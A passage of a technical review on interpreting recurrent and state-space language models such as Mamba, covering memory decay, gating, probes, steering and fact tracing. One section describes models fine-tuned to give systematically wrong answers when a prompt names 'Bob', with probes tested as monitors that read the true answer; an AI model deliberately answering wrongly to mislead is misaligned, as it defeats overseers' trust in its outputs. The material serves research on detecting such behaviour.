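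Research on transformers also shows why a decoder's failure to recover text is weak evidence that the text is lost. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different internal vectors at the last token, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from internal activity without training a decoder. Earlier methods used trained decoders and recovered prompts only approximately. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that internal activity can uniquely determine the text even when the text is hard to compute from it. These results concern transformers' activity at token positions and do not establish that Mamba's state preserves a whole text.

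The study is also unclear about where in a sequence tokens are lost most often. According to its text, tokens at the beginning were lost up to six times as often as those at the end, but the figure caption reports more errors at later positions. A decoder that builds on its own earlier output would tend to make more errors late in a text regardless of what the state contained.

### Early and late items in a list

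Researchers can also test a model's memory without a trained decoder by prompting the model to recall earlier text. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." The prompt then repeated the start of one statement ("Mike likes") for the model to complete. Across 50 lists for each position, recall was best for statements at the beginning and end of the list and worst in the middle. Psychologists call these advantages primacy and recency, and people show both when they memorise lists.

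Decay is a straightforward explanation for recency, because the forget gate has had fewer tokens over which to shrink the latest writes. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall at every position, and lowered it most for the most recent statements.

Primacy is harder to explain. To look for a mechanism, the researchers calculated the fraction of the first token's write that remains at the end of the list by multiplying each channel's forget factors from the second token onward. They classed a channel as long-term memory if more than 70 percent of its state entries kept at least 70 percent of that first write. Over 100 tokens, this requires an average forget factor of about 0.996. Layer 17 had unusually many of these channels.

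They then took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set the forget factors of those channels to zero while the model processed the first statement, which erased what the channels held at that point. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, they got a similar result with a looser definition of long memory, though the drop was smaller for lists of 32 statements, where the model already recalled the first one poorly.

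The experiment shows that the slow channels help the model recall early items, but slow forgetting alone cannot produce primacy. Later items written to the same channel go through fewer forget steps, so the middle of the list should survive at least as well as the beginning. Something must also favour the first items when the model writes or retrieves them. Airlangga and colleagues suggest that an empty starting state may favour whatever comes first. Consistent with this, replacing the usual zeros in layer 31's starting state with random numbers between 0 and 1 improved recall in the middle of the list. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, also found that SSMs trained on a balanced memorisation task mostly preserved the earliest items.

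The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's step size Δ, which controls both forgetting and writing. But their measurements do not fit the claim that repetition speeds up forgetting, because frequent repetition lowered Δ, and a lower Δ slows forgetting. A simpler explanation is that a shared verb leaves the question with only one clue to the right statement instead of two.

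Other models also develop a mixture of fast and slow memory. In the recurrent model described in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), 15 heads had the same design, but after training six had half-lives of 1 to 3 tokens and nine had half-lives of 5 to 322 tokens. The study did not remove the slow heads to test whether the model relies on them. In Mamba, long memory depends on Δ. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a Mamba layer can counteract decay by adjusting to its input. *Sessa* (2026) proves that forgetting is exponential unless the layer can keep Δ close to zero over a long stretch.

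As in other recall tests, a wrong answer here may mean that the model failed to retrieve information still held in its state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) found that, in one Mamba-2 prompt, the name of a city stayed readable in the state through the last token, but not consistently in the residual stream.

### Gates that receive information too late

If a model reads a question before a long text, it can store just the answer instead of everything it might be asked about. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) used this to test whether Mamba recalls poorly because its state is too small. The prompt names a person, lists a phonebook, and then asks for that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, even though a ten-digit number takes about 33 bits and each layer of the tested models has a state of more than a million values.

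Their explanation starts with Δ, which should be high for tokens worth storing and low for the rest. Each layer computes Δ only from the current token's representation, the vector it receives from the layer below, without using its own recurrent state.

Suppose the prompt asks for Jane Doe's number and the model reaches the digit 3 in her entry hundreds of tokens later. In the first layer, the vector for this 3 is almost the same as for any other 3 in the phonebook, so Δ is almost the same too. The model can mark the digit as relevant only by retrieving information about the question from the state in one layer and adding it to the vector that goes to the next. By the time the mark is clear, the lower layers have already written that token to their states and cannot change what they wrote.

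To test this, the researchers put the word "target" in front of the requested entry, so that the evidence of its relevance was right next to it. On long phonebooks, this more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from NVIDIA. It also improved the accuracy of Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model from Mistral. In a variant that replaced phone numbers with 20 professions, a linear probe could identify the requested profession from the state more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the word "target" was present. This suggests that without the word, the model had failed to store the answer properly.

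The causal evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers recorded Δ at the ten digits of the requested number in the flagged prompt and inserted those values into the run without the flag. This raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy in the flagged run to the unflagged level. Multiplying the unflagged values of Δ at the same tokens by a large constant made recall nearly perfect, while multiplying them by a small one reduced it to almost zero.

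They then measured how many layers the model needs to recognise the relevant entry. With the flag, a probe on the token's representation could separate the requested entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the probe needed nearly ten layers to reach its best performance. With or without the flag, the distinction began to appear in the gates near the layer where it first appeared in the representation, but it built up more slowly, over roughly ten layers. When the researchers patched Δ in more and more layers, starting from the bottom, most of the improvement came from the early-to-middle layers. In some of these, the representation already distinguished the relevant entry but Δ did not yet reflect it. Patching the whole representation, which also changes where the layer writes and what it reads, gave a similar pattern, so Δ appears to be the main problem.

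### Lack of room or poor selection

The phonebook experiments rule out a simple shortage of room, because the model could store the number once it had better values of Δ. Interference from other entries remains possible. Accuracy still declined with phonebook length when the flag was present, as one would expect if later entries weaken or obscure the stored number. Multiplying Δ should also help if interference is the problem, because it makes the number stand out more from the other entries. Poor selection and interference are closely linked, since a model that selects poorly also writes more irrelevant material.

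Arora, Timalsina and colleagues provide some evidence for the capacity account in *Just read twice* (2024). They trained recurrent models to find the element shared by two lists. A model reading left to right must remember the first list while it checks the second, so it should need less memory when the shorter list comes first. The models did better in that order, and the difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states. Recall also fell when Nazari and Rusch halved a Gated DeltaNet's state, although their method removed parts of the state that the model had learned to use.

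In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues repeated the whole prompt, so the model had already seen the question on the second pass. This raised the average score of 16 recurrent models on six tasks by 11.0 points. Among models trained on the same 50 billion tokens, Mamba improved by 11.8 points and a transformer by 10.0. The transformer keeps every token in its cache, so most of Mamba's gain may have little to do with limited memory.

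Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found signs of both problems in very small networks, whose recurrent layers had states of 1,024 numbers. A Gated DeltaNet layer recalled 8 key-value pairs perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 97 percent with 16 pairs and about 52 percent with 32. A capacity limit would produce this kind of gradual decline, but adding a short convolution raised accuracy on 32 pairs to 98 percent without enlarging the recurrent state. A two-layer network of the improved type scored about 2 percent, no better than chance, when it had to remember four pairs through a stretch of distractors. The score was about the same whether the text had 64 tokens or 256, whereas gradual decay would have produced lower scores at longer distances.

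Boesch and Wee got much better results by changing the training and keeping the architecture the same. They varied the distance between the pairs and the question, so that the network also trained on short, easy gaps. Seven of ten runs then scored above 80 percent on the 64-token task, and some reached 100. When the network always trained at the full distance, only one run in ten succeeded, even with several questions per text. The state therefore had enough room, but the network rarely learned from the usual training what to store in it and what to leave out. These networks read the text in both directions. A left-to-right version trained with varied distances and several questions per text succeeded in five of ten runs.

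*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) argues that Mamba-2 can break down on texts longer than those it was trained on because its state is so large that the model never learns to forget during training.

*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) gives further evidence of unused capacity in the state. Half the state predicted each stretch of text as well as the whole state did when the analysis chose which entries to keep after examining that same stretch. The study also found that Mamba models use different parts of the state for different inputs. It traced these shifts mainly to B, the vector that determines where in the state a token writes, and hardly at all to Δ. This is compatible with the phonebook results, because a model can direct a write to the right place and still make it too weak to survive.

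Yarden and colleagues tested only pure Mamba-2 models. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention also compute their gates from the current token's representation, so the same delay could occur in them. In a hybrid such as K3, however, the fourth layer can already attend directly to the question and pass information about it to the recurrent layers above, whose gates may then respond to it much sooner.

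## Probes on recurrent models and how they mislead

Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiments relied partly on a probe that identified the requested profession from Mamba-2's state. Probes take little compute to train and work on any list of numbers, so researchers tried them early on recurrent models, along with other tools developed for transformers. Most of this work examined the residual stream rather than the recurrent state. Later studies show that a probe can miss information that is present, or find it where it reveals little about how the model works.

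### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens, on Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and an early 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a matrix and an offset that convert the residual stream into an estimate of the model's final prediction. It predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. In Mamba's early layers it mostly returned the current input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into word scores. Both lenses read only the residual stream, so translating the recurrent state into words takes a different map, such as the Jacobian lens.

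The second method, activation steering, changes the model's activity instead of reading it. The researchers took multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream separately over answers that showed it and answers that did not, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a chat-tuned Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size. The probabilities of refusal and sycophancy hardly changed. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they overstate what steering would do at a layer chosen in advance.

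Paulo and colleagues then computed the same kind of difference for the recurrent state and added it to the state. This was the only one of their four methods that acted on the state directly, and it changed the behaviour of both Mamba and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state by changing what later tokens write to it.

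They also steered RWKV's state while it wrote stories about dogs. They took the difference between the states produced by "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state once, just before the reply. The model wrote its story in French. A similar vector for the style of a text message, added at double strength, reduced the story to "U ok?" These are selected examples, reported without a success rate, but they illustrate how a single change to the state can influence many later tokens, whereas the residual-stream method adds its vector at every token. Neither result shows that the model normally stores its choice of language along the direction the researchers used.

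Later work has also used steering to improve performance. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) multiplies selected activations in SSMs by a constant, which improved scores by an average of 8.27 percent across five models and six benchmarks.

### Models that learned to answer wrongly

In their fourth test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mamba and BTLM on eleven true-or-false tasks. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct answer on easy Alice prompts, then tested them on hard Bob prompts. A probe that succeeds on these can read the correct answer from the model's activity even when the model outputs a wrong one, so safety researchers are interested in using probes as monitors.

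They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best method on average used the difference between the mean activity for true and false examples. It scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, but the averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 |
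| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Multiplication | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Addition | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Squaring | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Modular addition | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The chance-level scores in the last two rows are hard to interpret. The models may never have computed the answers to the hard problems, or the direction that separated true from false on easy problems may not separate them on hard ones.

These probes also read the residual stream. In a pure Mamba model, any information at the last position about much earlier tokens must have passed through the recurrent states. A successful probe therefore shows that the states carried enough information to work out the answer, but not that any state contained the answer itself. The layers could have computed it at the last position from what they retrieved about the question.

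### Information stored by size

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and compares it with a cutoff. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks whose memory such a probe cannot read. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of recurrent network whose state is a single vector, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. Networks with a 64-number state repeated 97 percent of the sequences correctly. A linear probe on the same state recovered only 1 percent of the sequences, and a small neural network used as a probe recovered 4 percent.

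These GRUs stored each symbol along its own direction and marked its position by the size of the vector. The researchers illustrate the idea with a toy model that shrinks each successive symbol by a factor of 0.4. Suppose the letters a, b and c are the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sequence b, a, c then becomes

1 × b + 0.4 × a + 0.16 × c = (0.4, 1, 0.16).

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the letter with the largest number, b, and subtracts it, leaving (0.4, 0, 0.16). Now a has the largest number, and after another subtraction only c remains. This also works with repeated letters. The sequence b, b, a gives (0.16, 1.4, 0), and after the network subtracts the first b, b still has the largest number, 0.4. Keeping the factor below one half ensures that the numbers for the later letters never add up to more than the number for the current one. Csordás and colleagues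 call these "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

Now suppose we use a linear probe to detect whether the second letter is a. The first number in the vector is 0 or 0.16 if neither of the first two letters is a, 0.4 or 0.56 if only the second is, 1 or 1.16 if only the first is, and 1.4 or 1.56 if both are. A single cutoff can't separate these cases correctly, because the values when only the first letter is a fall between the two ranges where the second letter is a. Including the other two numbers doesn't help, because whatever the weights, the choice of first letter can shift the probe's weighted sum two and a half times as far as the choice of second letter.

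A probe that removed the symbols from the state one by one recovered 97 percent of the sequences. The researchers also edited the state by subtracting one symbol and adding another, scaled for its position. The 64-number network then repeated the edited sequence correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when they fixed the scaling instead of learning it.

This code appeared in smaller networks. Those with 512 or more numbers had room to give each position its own directions, which linear probes read with at least 97 percent accuracy. The code also depends on feeding each symbol the network produces back into it, because the symbol determines what to subtract. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-number networks without that feedback, a linear probe recovered 89 percent of the sequences.

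*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports a related code in a network that repeats English words. Each speech sound's contribution was smaller at later positions in the word, and its direction also rotated. Edits that included the rotation worked better than edits that changed only the size. A probe designed for the onion code could therefore miss part of a similar code.

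Neither study tested SSMs. A forget gate does shrink each write as it ages, so the newest write is the largest. But if the gate is 0.99, the writes of neighbouring tokens differ in size by only 1 percent, which is too little to separate them reliably. An onion code in such a layer would need much faster forgetting, or separate keys to help distinguish the tokens.

Using a more powerful probe is risky because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out, its success may come from the probe itself. For example, a probe that can add could report the sum of two numbers from a state that stored only the two numbers.

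### States that look almost identical

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, trained probes on the recurrent state. Mamba-130M's final states after different sentences pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A probe trained to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not, so its predictions had no correlation with the correct labels. Probes on layer outputs reached correlations of about 0.25.

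Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to anisotropy, meaning that the vectors tend to point in a narrow range of directions. But vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in a useful way. The cosine similarity of (100, 1) and (100, −1) is 0.9998, yet subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Their probe first normalised each sentence's vector separately, which does not remove a component that all the sentences share. Standardising each coordinate across sentences would remove it.

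Other results in the same study suggest that the states were not effectively constant. A probe on them classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0 percent accuracy in a single run, compared with 84.4 percent for averaged layer outputs. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, the layer outputs at the ends of 32-token segments were more similar to one another than the states were (0.9999 against 0.9992). Yet outputs taken in the same way gave one of the better results on grammaticality, so anisotropy alone cannot explain why the probe on the state failed.

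The probe also never received the full state. Each channel in this model keeps 16 numbers, and Wagh and Singh averaged them into one. Averaging the rows (0, 4) and (2, 5) of the state from the worked example would give (1, 4.5), and neither stored value would be recoverable. The experiment shows that this average is a poor input for this probe, but it doesn't establish that the state lacks information about grammar.

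The researchers suspect that Mamba's learned weights push most writes in a similar direction, but they have not tested this. Das and Zhu's *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models* describes a possibly related problem, in which hidden states become harder to distinguish in deeper layers. The paper attributes this to decay rates that cluster in a narrow range.

### Deleting what the probe found

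After a probe finds a variable, researchers often delete the direction the probe uses and check whether the model still works. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this procedure on three tasks: tracking whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones (parity), tracking the depth of nested brackets, and combining a series of reorderings of three objects. The study used small four-layer models and fine-tuned versions of Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M. It probed and edited only the residual stream.

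In the fine-tuned Mamba, deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect on parity. On brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Deleting a direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points.

Jiang also used activation patching on pairs of sequences with different answers, copying the residual stream at the answer position, just before the last layer, from one run into the other. This recovered 97.5 percent of the difference in the correct answer's score on parity and 98.4 percent on brackets. The copied vector contained nearly all the information used to produce the output, even though deleting a single direction from it had little effect on parity.

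Deleting the probe's direction did not remove the parity information, so we cannot conclude that the model did not rely on it. In a small Mamba trained on parity, a new probe trained after the deletion scored 98.8 percent, compared with 98.7 before it. Jiang explains this with a vector that holds the same answer y twice, as (y, y). If a probe uses the first number and we delete it, the vector becomes (0, y), and a new probe can read the second number just as well. The model may depend on either copy or on both.

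A stronger test deletes one direction, trains a new probe, deletes the direction that probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe can find the answer. When Jiang removed about 255 of 768 directions from the fine-tuned Mamba in this way, the model lost 89 percent of its advantage over guessing on parity. Removing the same number of random directions reduced that advantage by 1.3 percent. The model therefore relied on information that the probes could read. The erasure was incomplete, since a new probe scored 63.5 percent where guessing would score 50.

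One of the small Mamba models behaved differently. Removing 23 directions from its last layer reduced a new probe to chance accuracy, but the model still solved parity. Everything that affects the output must pass through that layer, so the answer presumably survived in a form that no linear probe could read.

### The state sink

Heads with less clear signals may matter too. In Mamba models, the step size Δ tends to be unusually large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker. Researchers call this the state sink, by analogy with the attention sink, transformers' tendency to direct much of their attention to the first token.

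*Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026) reported that a simple search for the heads responsible for a behavior finds a small group that carries it out but misses a much larger group that detects the same tokens. The revised version, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026), instead emphasizes that different searches find different groups of heads, and that more than one of these groups can matter.

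They searched without a trained classifier, by measuring how strongly each head's Δ signal responded to several types of token in a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. They found 254 heads, about 5 percent, that responded strongly only to the opening marker. When they silenced the outputs of these heads, the model's loss on the next eight tokens rose by 1.7 nats more than when they silenced random groups of the same size. A rise of 1.7 nats means the model gives the correct token about a fifth of its former probability.

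A second search picked the 254 heads with the highest activation. Only 13 of them were in the first group, yet silencing this second group raised loss by 2.4 nats relative to random groups. But those 13 heads accounted for much of the effect. When they were excluded, silencing the second group had no clear effect on the tokens after the opening marker, while silencing the first still raised loss by 0.8 nats. The evidence for two separate groups is better for predicting line breaks, where both groups still had effects of 6.6 and 1.7 nats without the shared heads.

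Jiang and Zhang next altered the signal they had used to identify the first group of heads, the part of Δ that depends on the current token. This changed loss by at most 0.16 nats in the two Mamba-2 models they tested, while silencing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads were important, but mostly not because of that signal. The result does not show that Δ is unimportant in general, because the intervention left each head's default step size in place. Yarden and colleagues also found that changing Δ at the digits of a phone number largely determined whether Mamba-2 could recall it.

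Silencing the first group also reduced recall of a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text from 30 successes in 30 trials to none. Silencing other heads with similarly strong Δ signals left recall intact. In the same test on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, silencing either set of channels eliminated recall, so the result was less specific.

### Controls for a probe result

A probing study must first establish exactly which numbers it reads and changes, and this is easy to get wrong in Mamba. The standard code returns each block's output separately from the residual stream, without yet adding it to the stream. Jiang found that the stream with and without that output differed by about 31 percent in the middle of the model and by more than 90 percent at either end. A study that trained its probe on one version and edited the other would be comparing different things.

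A probe can also read some variables that the model never learned to track. Bracket depth, for example, is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and a recurrent state that adds up its tokens will contain something close to those counts. Training the same probe on the token counts alone, and on the state of a model with random weights, would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the model's training. Training it on shuffled labels would show how much it can memorise. When some labels are more common than others, researchers should also compare the probe with always guessing the most common one. On the grammaticality test, labelling every sentence grammatical gives 69 percent accuracy.

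A probe that finds nothing may itself be at fault, as with a failed text reconstruction. Csordás and colleagues knew this had happened with their small GRUs because the networks could repeat the sequences and a decoder with the same structure read the state with 98 percent accuracy. For a recurrent state, it makes sense to standardise its values and keep the key dimension before trying a more flexible probe.

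A successful probe should also work in situations unlike those in its training data, such as hard Bob prompts after training on easy Alice prompts. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need to intervene and then train a new probe to check what the intervention removed. The comparison with random deletions matters most when the deletion is large. On brackets, Pythia lost 42 percent of its advantage over guessing when 256 random directions were removed, so much of the damage from removing the probe's directions may have had nothing to do with brackets. To support a claim that particular heads are responsible, researchers can search again with a different criterion and then silence the heads that only one of the searches found.

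Jiang's deletions all acted on the residual stream. To show that a model uses information in its recurrent state, researchers have to change the state itself, leave the current token's residual stream alone, and compare the result with a random change of the same size. In a hybrid model, they also have to account for the attention layers' cache.

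## Tracing and editing facts as they pass through the recurrence

A recurrent state sums its writes, but because the update is linear, a researcher can still calculate how much each earlier token contributes to what a layer reads later. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) used this property to express each Mamba layer as a table of token-to-token weights, much like a transformer's attention weights. Other researchers then cut connections between tokens to find which ones a model needs to recall a fact.

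### Unrolling the recurrence

Suppose the state starts empty and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the inputs from the first three tokens. After the first token the state is B₁x₁. The second token shrinks this and adds its own write, which gives A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂. After the third, the state is A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃. The layer multiplies the state by C₃ to get its output, so the output is a weighted sum of the three inputs. In general, the weight of token j in the output at token i is

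weight(i, j) = Cᵢ × (Aᵢ × Aᵢ₋₁ × … × Aⱼ₊₁) × Bⱼ

The weight of token j at token i is the read vector at token i, times all the decay since token j, times the write vector at token j. For a state with a single number, if B₁ = 2, A₂ = 0.9, A₃ = 0.5 and C₃ = 1, the first token has a weight of 0.9 at the third. Mamba-1 has several numbers in each channel's state, so the weight for a channel is the sum of the weights for each number.

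Unlike softmax's, these weights can be negative and need not sum to one. There are also far more of them. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads, and each channel produces one table of weights for every number in its state. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get a readable map, but averaging can hide large weights of opposite sign.

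The same unrolling works for the delta rule, except that the decay factors become matrices that also erase. In the worked example, the first and third tokens write under the key (1, 0) and the second writes under (0, 1). For the query (1, 0), plain linear attention gives the three tokens weights of 1, 0 and 1. The delta rule gives them weights of 0, 0 and 1, which shows that the third token has overwritten the first.

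It leaves out the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence and the gate that filters the output afterwards. It can also understate a token's influence. For example, a line break with a very large step size may have almost no weight at later tokens but still affect them strongly, because it shrinks the weights of all the tokens before it. In higher layers, the vector at one position already contains information from earlier positions, so a large weight on the position of "Jordan" may reflect earlier tokens rather than the word itself.

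### Recalling a fact learned in training

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) studies facts the model learned in training, not facts given in the prompt. The recurrence therefore only has to carry information about the subject to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the answer. The researchers ran Mamba-2.8B on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same prompt with Pelé as the subject, which lowers the probability of "basketball". They then copied one internal vector from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of that drop it reversed.

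Across 400 facts, copying the residual stream worked at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, with a sharp switch after about layer 46 of 64. The outputs of the recurrence had a strong effect only at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which suggests that these layers use the recurrence to retrieve what the model has worked out about the subject. The transformer Pythia-2.8B showed a similar pattern, but used attention for the retrieval.

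The researchers also edited facts with ROME, a method developed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a value for a key, and adds a table of products to the matrix so that the key for, say, Emmanuel Macron returns a different country. The addition has the same form as a write to a recurrent state, but it changes the model's weights, so it affects every later text. On 2,000 test facts, the edits worked in a wide range of early and middle layers and in any of three matrices. They worked best in the matrix that converts a layer's result into its contribution to the residual stream.

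Edits succeed in many places, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers in which the places that activation patching identified were not necessarily the best ones to edit.

### Removing a write and removing a read

To trace the route more directly, they blocked chosen tokens from passing anything on through the convolution and recurrence, ten layers at a time, by replacing each token's input with an average over 10,000 other tokens. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer most in the earliest layers, where the model assembles names that span several tokens, and again around layers 43 to 48. Blocking the other words, which specify the fact to recall about the subject, lowered that probability by up to 50 percent in the early-middle layers.

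This removes a write for every later token, so the damage may arise at the words in between rather than at the final one. Sen Sharma and colleagues thought it would be hard to cut a single connection in Mamba, because the convolution and the nonlinear function after it blend neighbouring tokens. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did it in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* by setting one entry of the implicit attention table to zero. This stops one later token from reading the write, which stays in the state for the others.

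They tested 672 facts that all their models answered correctly, blocking information flow between chosen tokens in nine consecutive layers at a time. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, as in GPT-2, the answer became much less likely when the last token could not read from the subject in layers somewhat past the middle. GPT-2 depended on the words describing the relation in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in late layers. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, but the Mamba models did not.

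Endy and colleagues then sorted each layer's features by how fast they decay. Cutting the slowest-decaying third between the subject and the last token did nearly as much damage as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-decaying third did almost none. This fits the list-memory experiments, in which early items depended on a few slow channels.

When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token in Mamba-1 from reading its own write in the final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They do not explain why. Blocking this connection also puts the late layers in a condition that never occurred in training, so the result does not establish that the connection normally suppresses facts.

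The cuts also leave the convolution intact. With the usual width of four tokens, it can carry information three positions forward in each layer, or 27 positions over nine layers. Many of the test prompts are shorter than that, so some information about the subject could have reached the last token this way. The experiment shows that the direct read matters, but not that it is the only path or what information it retrieves.

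### Recalling a pair from the prompt

The most detailed evidence on facts that appear only in the prompt comes from small models trained on associative recall. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave such models 32 key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by one of the keys. They replaced the earlier occurrence of that key with a different key, which ruins recall, and then restored the original vector at one position just before the second layer. If restoring a position recovers the answer, the model held the information there just before the second layer.

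There were two patterns, induction and direct retrieval. In induction, the first layer attaches the key to its value, so the vector at 3 also records that C came before it. The second layer then finds that vector when C appears again. In direct retrieval, the first layer has already brought the answer to the final key. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models.

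| Architecture | No intervention | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, so it has a recurrent state too. Its results look like the transformer's because it joins the key to the value in one layer and retrieves the pair in another. Mamba has a convolution and a recurrence inside each layer. Arora and colleagues intervened between them and found that the convolution joins the key to the value and the recurrence retrieves the pair. Mamba did not learn the task without a convolution at least two tokens wide.

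In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, however, the convolution passed the key's information to the next key, so the model would store "C 3" when it read F. The hand-built version of Mamba that Koren and colleagues analysed writes the pair one token earlier, at the value. A researcher who looked for the pair in the write at 3 would find nothing useful in most of these models and might wrongly conclude that the state did not hold it.

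The mechanism also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues built a second test from an artificial grammar in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart. Even without convolutions, Mamba learned this task through two-layer induction and gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4 percent. Two Mamba models can therefore perform similarly while storing the same information in different places.

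### Does a gain confirm the explanation?

These experiments mostly disrupt part of the model and measure how much performance drops. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* instead looks for a place where information passes through too narrow a channel, amplifies the activity there, and treats better performance as evidence that the bottleneck was real.

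The search began by splitting each layer's weights into simple parts, only a few of which are active for any given input. The study then calculated the entropy of the parts' contributions in each layer, which is high when the contributions are spread across many parts. In Mamba-130M, entropy peaked at 1.19 in layer 20 of 24, compared with 1.02 and 0.92 in the layers on either side. The study selected the 668 of that layer's 768 activity values that varied strongly with the input and set each to zero in turn. It then multiplied by five the 435 values whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 2 percent, and doubled another 155 whose removal made little difference.

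It tuned these choices on general text and repeated the procedure for other models. The average gain of 8.27 percent covers five models according to the conference abstract and seven according to the full paper.

There are several reasons to doubt the explanation, even if the gain is real:

- High entropy means that the work is spread over many parts, which is the reverse of a narrow channel. Layer 20 also had the highest effective rank of any group of layers in the study.
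- The intervention amplifies 590 of the 768 values, so it is closer to turning up a whole layer than to widening a few blocked routes.
- The number 768 is the width of Mamba-130M's residual stream. Each layer's recurrent state has 24,576 numbers, so the method appears to scale what the layer passes on and not what it remembers.
- On an instruction-following benchmark, the comparison of layers lists 72.5 percent for steering layer 20 and 72.5 percent for no steering. Steering nearby layers lowered the score to between 59 and 69 percent. Layer 20 was thus the least harmful place to intervene, but this comparison shows no gain.

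The study also retrained Mamba with a redesigned architecture, which did better on long-context benchmarks. But the redesign combined seven changes, including some added attention, and the study did not test them separately.

Amplifying a layer could help without relieving a bottleneck, for instance by correcting a poor balance between that layer and the rest. The phonebook experiments by Yarden and colleagues are more convincing because their explanation was specific to one gate at ten tokens, and changing that gate at those tokens could either improve or ruin recall.

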